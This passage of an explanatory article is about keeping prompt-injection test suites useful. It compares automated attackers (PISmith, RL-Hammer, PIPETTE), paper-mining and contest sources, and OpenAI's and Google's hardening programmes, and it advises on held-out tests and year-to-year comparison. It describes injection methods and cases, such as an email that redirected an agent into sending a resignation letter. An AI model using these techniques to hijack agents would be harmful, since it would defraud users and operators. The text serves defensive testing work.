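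*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on its models, gives better evidence that a model itself improved. It compares successive versions using the same attack methods, which write new injections instead of replaying old ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash resisted two of the methods better than Gemini 1.5 Flash did. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests by July 2026, meaning they scored too close to perfect for the tests to be of much use.

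A good score on familiar attacks is weak evidence of how a system will handle new ones. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that attacks adapted to published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection could get past them. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) likewise describe in *PIArena* many defences that looked effective at first but proved weak against more varied attacks.

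Filters that detect attacks can also become outdated. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that one detector had a perfect F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) on a test that overlapped with public data, but scored zero on 200 prompts it hadn't seen. The contrast is probably exaggerated, because those prompts come from JailbreakBench's list of behaviours. They are plain requests with no jailbreak added, so a jailbreak detector may have had little to detect.

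Age alone is a bad reason to drop an attack, though. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that PAP, a method from 2024, was the most effective of those it tested against Fable 5.1, the newest model in the study. PAP rewrites a request persuasively, with no further refinement, and was also the cheapest method tested.

Keeping test material confidential should help it stay useful for longer. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) scored 26 benchmarks on how long their results were likely to stay meaningful, and found that few did well. All the low scorers could have improved substantially by keeping more of their material confidential. This finding is a prediction based on known ways benchmarks fail. There were too few long-lived benchmarks to check it against how scores changed over time.

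### A bigger collection and a weaker defence

Attacks added to a collection may repeat those already in it. A November 2026 study by He and colleagues tested this by using attacks to retrain the models they had succeeded against. The researchers ran RL-Hammer and PISmith against Qwen3-4B on 560 tasks, each with a user's request and an attacker's goal. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

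He and colleagues then retrained Qwen3-4B on each collection and attacked the results in three new ways: a static attack that imitates chat formatting, TAP, and a genetic search over a grid of attacks. They used 40 tasks from AgentDojo and recorded the most successful of the three attacks on each retrained model. They repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, and with a second retraining method in which the model learns to copy what it does when no attack is present. They also tested their own attacker, which is part of a system called PIPETTE. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 40, in which the best attack hijacked the retrained model:

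| Model and retraining method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, copying | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups. But two of those differences are only one or two tasks, and on Llama the collections were nearly the same size (1,783 attacks and 1,671). The main evidence that a bigger collection can do harm is therefore the gap between the 19 and the 11. If the two results were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The study supports a weaker claim much better, that thousands of extra attacks may add nothing to a defence.

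That result is still awkward for anyone who buys red teaming by volume. A vendor may advertise thousands of successful attacks, but Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, questions how many of them were the same attack.

### Counting techniques instead of wordings

The two older attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, already had a reward or setting meant to encourage variety. PISmith's favours less predictable words, but weakens once attacks start to succeed. RL-Hammer's compares whole texts, but the attacker satisfied it with superficial changes.

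Comparing whole texts fails to detect when two attacks use the same idea in different words. For example, one email might complain about a late kettle and another about a cracked lamp, with different names, order numbers and amounts, while both pretend that the agent has already finished the customer's task. An agent that learns to see through this pretence will resist both emails, but otherwise it will probably fall for both.

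PIPETTE therefore groups attacks by how they redirect the agent:

1. A language model reads each successful attack and describes its techniques, leaving out the particular task. An example would be passing off the attacker's goal as an item on the agent's own to-do list.
2. Another model turns each description into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. An algorithm called sparse dictionary learning finds 32 basic techniques, such that a combination of a few of them approximates each description. One attack can use several.
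4. When a new attack arrives, a grader is shown the closest known techniques and rates how fully they explain it. The rating becomes a score, *E*, from 0 (unexplained) to 1 (fully explained).

The attacker then earns an extra reward for coverage:

*r* = *s*(1 − *E*)

where *s* is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it doesn't. A working attack with an *E* of 0.9 earns 0.1, and one with an *E* of 0.2 earns 0.8. A failed attack earns nothing, however original it is, so the attacker can't collect the reward by writing nonsense. PIPETTE rebuilds the list of techniques every 25 training steps and keeps the earlier ones, which stops the attacker from going back to an old technique and being paid for it again.

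This attacker broke 70.54% of the tasks on Qwen3-4B, slightly more than PISmith. It collected 8,299 working attacks on Qwen3-4B and 2,112 on Llama, and its attacks produced the strongest defence in all four setups. The techniques in its collections also better explained a set of unseen attacks. Its average score reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B, while RL-Hammer's levelled off near 0.20 and PISmith's stopped improving early.

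The explanation is plausible but unproved. PIPETTE's collections were also the largest, and He and colleagues don't claim that narrow coverage was the only reason the others did worse. Nobody has checked the grader against human labels, and the model that wrote the descriptions had only 1.7 billion parameters.

The 40 tasks are also a narrow test. He and colleagues chose tasks where static attacks had already worked on the unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the rates describe known weak spots and not agents in general. The tasks contain only 17 different attacker goals, and all ten Slack tasks share one. The comparison of collections covered only two small models. The complete system, which also teaches the agent to check that each action serves the user, did well on models of up to 27 billion parameters. Searches of about 250 attempts hijacked the agent in at most four of the 40 tasks. But the attacking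 model had only four billion parameters, and a stronger one might well do better.

The shop doesn't need dictionary learning to use the idea. Somebody can read its 200 attack emails in an afternoon and label each with its main technique. If *p*ᵢ is the share of emails that use technique *i*, a measure that ecologists use for species gives the effective number of techniques:

*N* = 1 / Σ *p*ᵢ²

If 170 emails use one technique and three others have ten each, *N* = 1 / (0.85² + 3 × 0.05²), or about 1.4. The suite contains four techniques but is hardly more varied than a suite with one. An even split would give 4.

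Task variety also matters. When Yin and colleagues trained PISmith on a wider range of tasks, its average success rate on a single attempt against a defended model rose from 87% to 99%. This gives the shop a reason to place the same trick in a complaint, an attachment and a delivery note.

### Where new attacks come from

Getting attacks from open probe libraries takes the least work, since an attack that one person adds to garak reaches everyone else with the next release. But months may pass before someone contributes a new attack, and model developers can download the same release and train on it. The libraries also won't cover a particular shop's refund policy, because nobody outside the shop will contribute a probe for it.

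Software can shorten part of the wait for new attacks to be added to a collection. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches an academic database for jailbreak papers from the past year and scores them for novelty and reported success. A language model then writes code for the promising methods and for new combinations of their ideas. The system tests each attack on part of HarmBench and reworks the code if the success rate is below 30%.

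AutoRedTeamer started with four attacks written by people and added eight. Against Llama 3.1 70B, the original four succeeded on 75% of requests, the new eight on 78%, and all 12 together on 82%. Adding the new attacks took only 82 queries but raised the success rate by a modest seven points. The full system had a 28% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, twice that of the best alternative. On GPT-4o, it reached 69%, compared with 76% for an older method.

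These are 2024 models, and the 30% threshold looks too high for a robust target. It would have rejected the whole system if applied to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AutoRedTeamer also draws only on published research, and it wasn't built for attacks on agents. A program that reads strangers' papers and turns them into code is exposed to prompt injection, so a team that uses one should run the code in isolation.

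Public contests collect attacks from people who don't usually write research papers. Gray Swan, a security company, relaunched its Arena in October 2026 with a contest in indirect prompt injection (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes, and Gray Swan released new scenarios each week until 2 November. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne.

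That kind of contestant may be getting rarer. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. Contestants also attack only what the organisers set up and reward. The agent in a public contest is usually no more than similar to the shop's, and the shop has to wait for somebody to publish the attacks.

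Real incidents show what criminals try. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes injections found on web pages outside the laboratory. For the shop, the most useful incident is an email that got money out of its own agent. The shop can add that email to its collection at no further cost, but only after losing the money, and an injection that leaves no trace in the agent's reply may never be noticed.

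Large laboratories can attack each version of a system before releasing it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company protects its Atlas browser agent. An attacking model trained by reinforcement learning proposes an injection, and a simulator returns the agent's full predicted reasoning and actions. The attacking model revises the injection several times before choosing a final version. OpenAI then retrains the agent on the attacks that worked and repairs the safeguards around it. It can also add tactics seen in real use to this process.

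In one of these attacks, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but an email made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead. OpenAI reports that the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports. It gives no success rates from before and after retraining, so the size of the improvement is unknown. According to *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's later attacker, GPT-Red, helped to harden GPT-5.6, but OpenAI considers it too effective to release.

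Google runs a similar programme for Gemini, in which attacks run continuously against past, current and future versions (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*). The researchers develop each injection on one set of invented conversations and test it on another, so it can't score well merely by suiting one conversation. To create training data, they give a model a few successful injections and have it adapt them to thousands of new situations.

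PIPETTE's warning applies to the last step. Thousands of adaptations of a few attacks may cover many situations but few techniques. Shi and colleagues value the method for its range of writing styles and scenarios, which doesn't measure how many techniques it covers. They acknowledge that nobody can list every possible attack and that a model trained this way still needs other defences around it.

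The delays below are rough estimates:

| Source | Delay | Cost to the user | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open probe libraries | Weeks to months after discovery | Almost nothing | Unpublished attacks and the application's own rules |
| Systems that read papers | Days after publication | Low, plus checking the code | Anything researchers haven't published |
| Public contests | Months to organise and publish | High for sponsors, low for others | Scenarios that the organisers left out |
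| Incidents | None, but the harm comes first | The loss itself | Attacks that nobody notices |
| Retrained attackers | Can run before release | Very high | Goals and techniques that the training doesn't reward |

The shop can't train its own GPT-Red, but it benefits indirectly from such work when it moves to a newer model. Its own effort is better spent on the refund policy, real suspicious emails from customers, and an occasional visit from the consultant.

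### Maintaining a suite

New attacks are of little use if they push out the old ones or if developers tune the agent to them within a week. The shop can avoid both problems by dividing its suite into three parts:

- **Fixed.** These are the regression tests made from past findings, plus a sample of ordinary attacks that never changes. They run on every change.
- **Renewed.** These attacks look for new faults. Each month the developers replace perhaps a quarter of them, starting with the most common technique. They run nightly.
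- **Held out.** These are the attacks that the shop hides from its developers until a major release. The consultant or somebody else outside the team keeps them, and nobody uses them to adjust the agent.

The held-out part needs the strictest rules. The keeper can pick it at random from each month's new attacks, so it is about as difficult as the renewed part. All rewordings of one email should go in the same part, because an attack isn't really held out if the developers have already seen it with a different order number. If 1% of the renewed attacks work and 6% of the held-out ones do, the developers have probably tuned the agent to the tests they can see.

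When a held-out attack succeeds, the developers need to know enough to fix the fault. Maple and colleagues suggest telling developers about the general failure and keeping the test itself secret. The keeper might report that the agent trusts instructions in delivery notes, without showing the developers the note. If the developers need the text, the attack moves to the fixed part and the keeper replaces it in the held-out set. The keeper should also check whether the company hosting the model may train on what customers send it, because the secret attacks could then end up in the next model's training data.

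Some tests eventually have to go, since every test takes time and money. It makes sense to retire a test when the agent no longer has the function it attacks, the shop has changed the rule it checks, or another test using the same technique has given the same result for months. If a test always fails and holds up releases, that is a reason to fix the agent rather than retire the test.

It is harder to decide whether to keep a test that the agent always passes. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 21% chance of failing on 30 nights in a row (0.95³⁰), but only a 1% chance of failing on 90. After 90 clean nights, the shop could run the attack monthly instead of deleting it, and return it to nightly runs whenever the model changes. It should also occasionally run the whole suite on a deliberately weak copy of the agent. If the attacks fail there too, the tests are probably broken.

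### Comparing results across years

A changing suite makes the yearly figures hard to compare. The simplest solution is to run both suites on both versions of the agent when the suite changes. For the shop, the results might be:

| | Last year's suite | This year's suite |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's agent | 6% | 12% |
| This year's agent | 2% | 9% |

The agent's rate fell by two-thirds on the old attacks and by a quarter on the new ones, which suggests that much of the improvement on the old attacks came from familiarity. A report that gave only the figure for each year's own suite would show a rise from 6% to 9%, and the managers would wrongly conclude that the agent had got worse.

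The shop can link results across several years the way statisticians link price indices when the goods in the basket change. If last year's agent is set at 100, this year's scores 100 × 9/12 = 75, and next year's score is 75 multiplied by the ratio from the next suite. With 1,200 tests per agent, the true value of the 75 could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 95, and each further link adds uncertainty.

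This works only while old versions remain available, and hosting companies withdraw old models. The shop should run the new suite on the old agent before its model is withdrawn. It could also keep a copy of the agent on an open model, which nobody can withdraw, as a fixed reference.

The comparison is also unfair if the new attacks were developed against one of the two versions. Attacks the consultant built to beat this year's agent will make it look worse than last year's. This year's agent will look better if the attacks had already beaten last year's and led to repairs. Attacks from an outside library or contest are more neutral.

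Google avoids part of the problem by keeping the method of generating attacks constant, rather than the attacks themselves. Each version of Gemini is tested with injections written for it, and Shi and colleagues report how often the best injection worked and how many queries it took to find. A version that takes ten times as many queries to beat is harder to attack, even if the final success rate is the same. When a team upgrades the model that writes its attacks, it needs to run the old and new attackers once on the same version of the agent. Otherwise, it can't tell whether a higher success rate comes from a better attacker or a weaker agent.

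The judge also has to stay the same, or the new judge has to evaluate the saved replies from both years. Changing the judge between two annual reports could distort a trend as badly as it distorted the rankings of attacks that Nguyen and colleagues compared.

Even a careful programme sometimes has to change its methods in ways that make new results hard to compare with earlier ones. The MLCommons benchmark has measured the Resilience Gap since version 0.5, but version 1.0 introduced new procedures for selecting requests and models and for judging replies. Any of these changes could explain a difference between the two versions' figures. Maple and colleagues treat 1.0 as the reference point for later releases, though they already plan more attacks and better human labelling for 1.1. Unless they run both 1.0 and 1.1 on some of the same models, readers won't be able to tell how much of any change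 in the results is due to the models.
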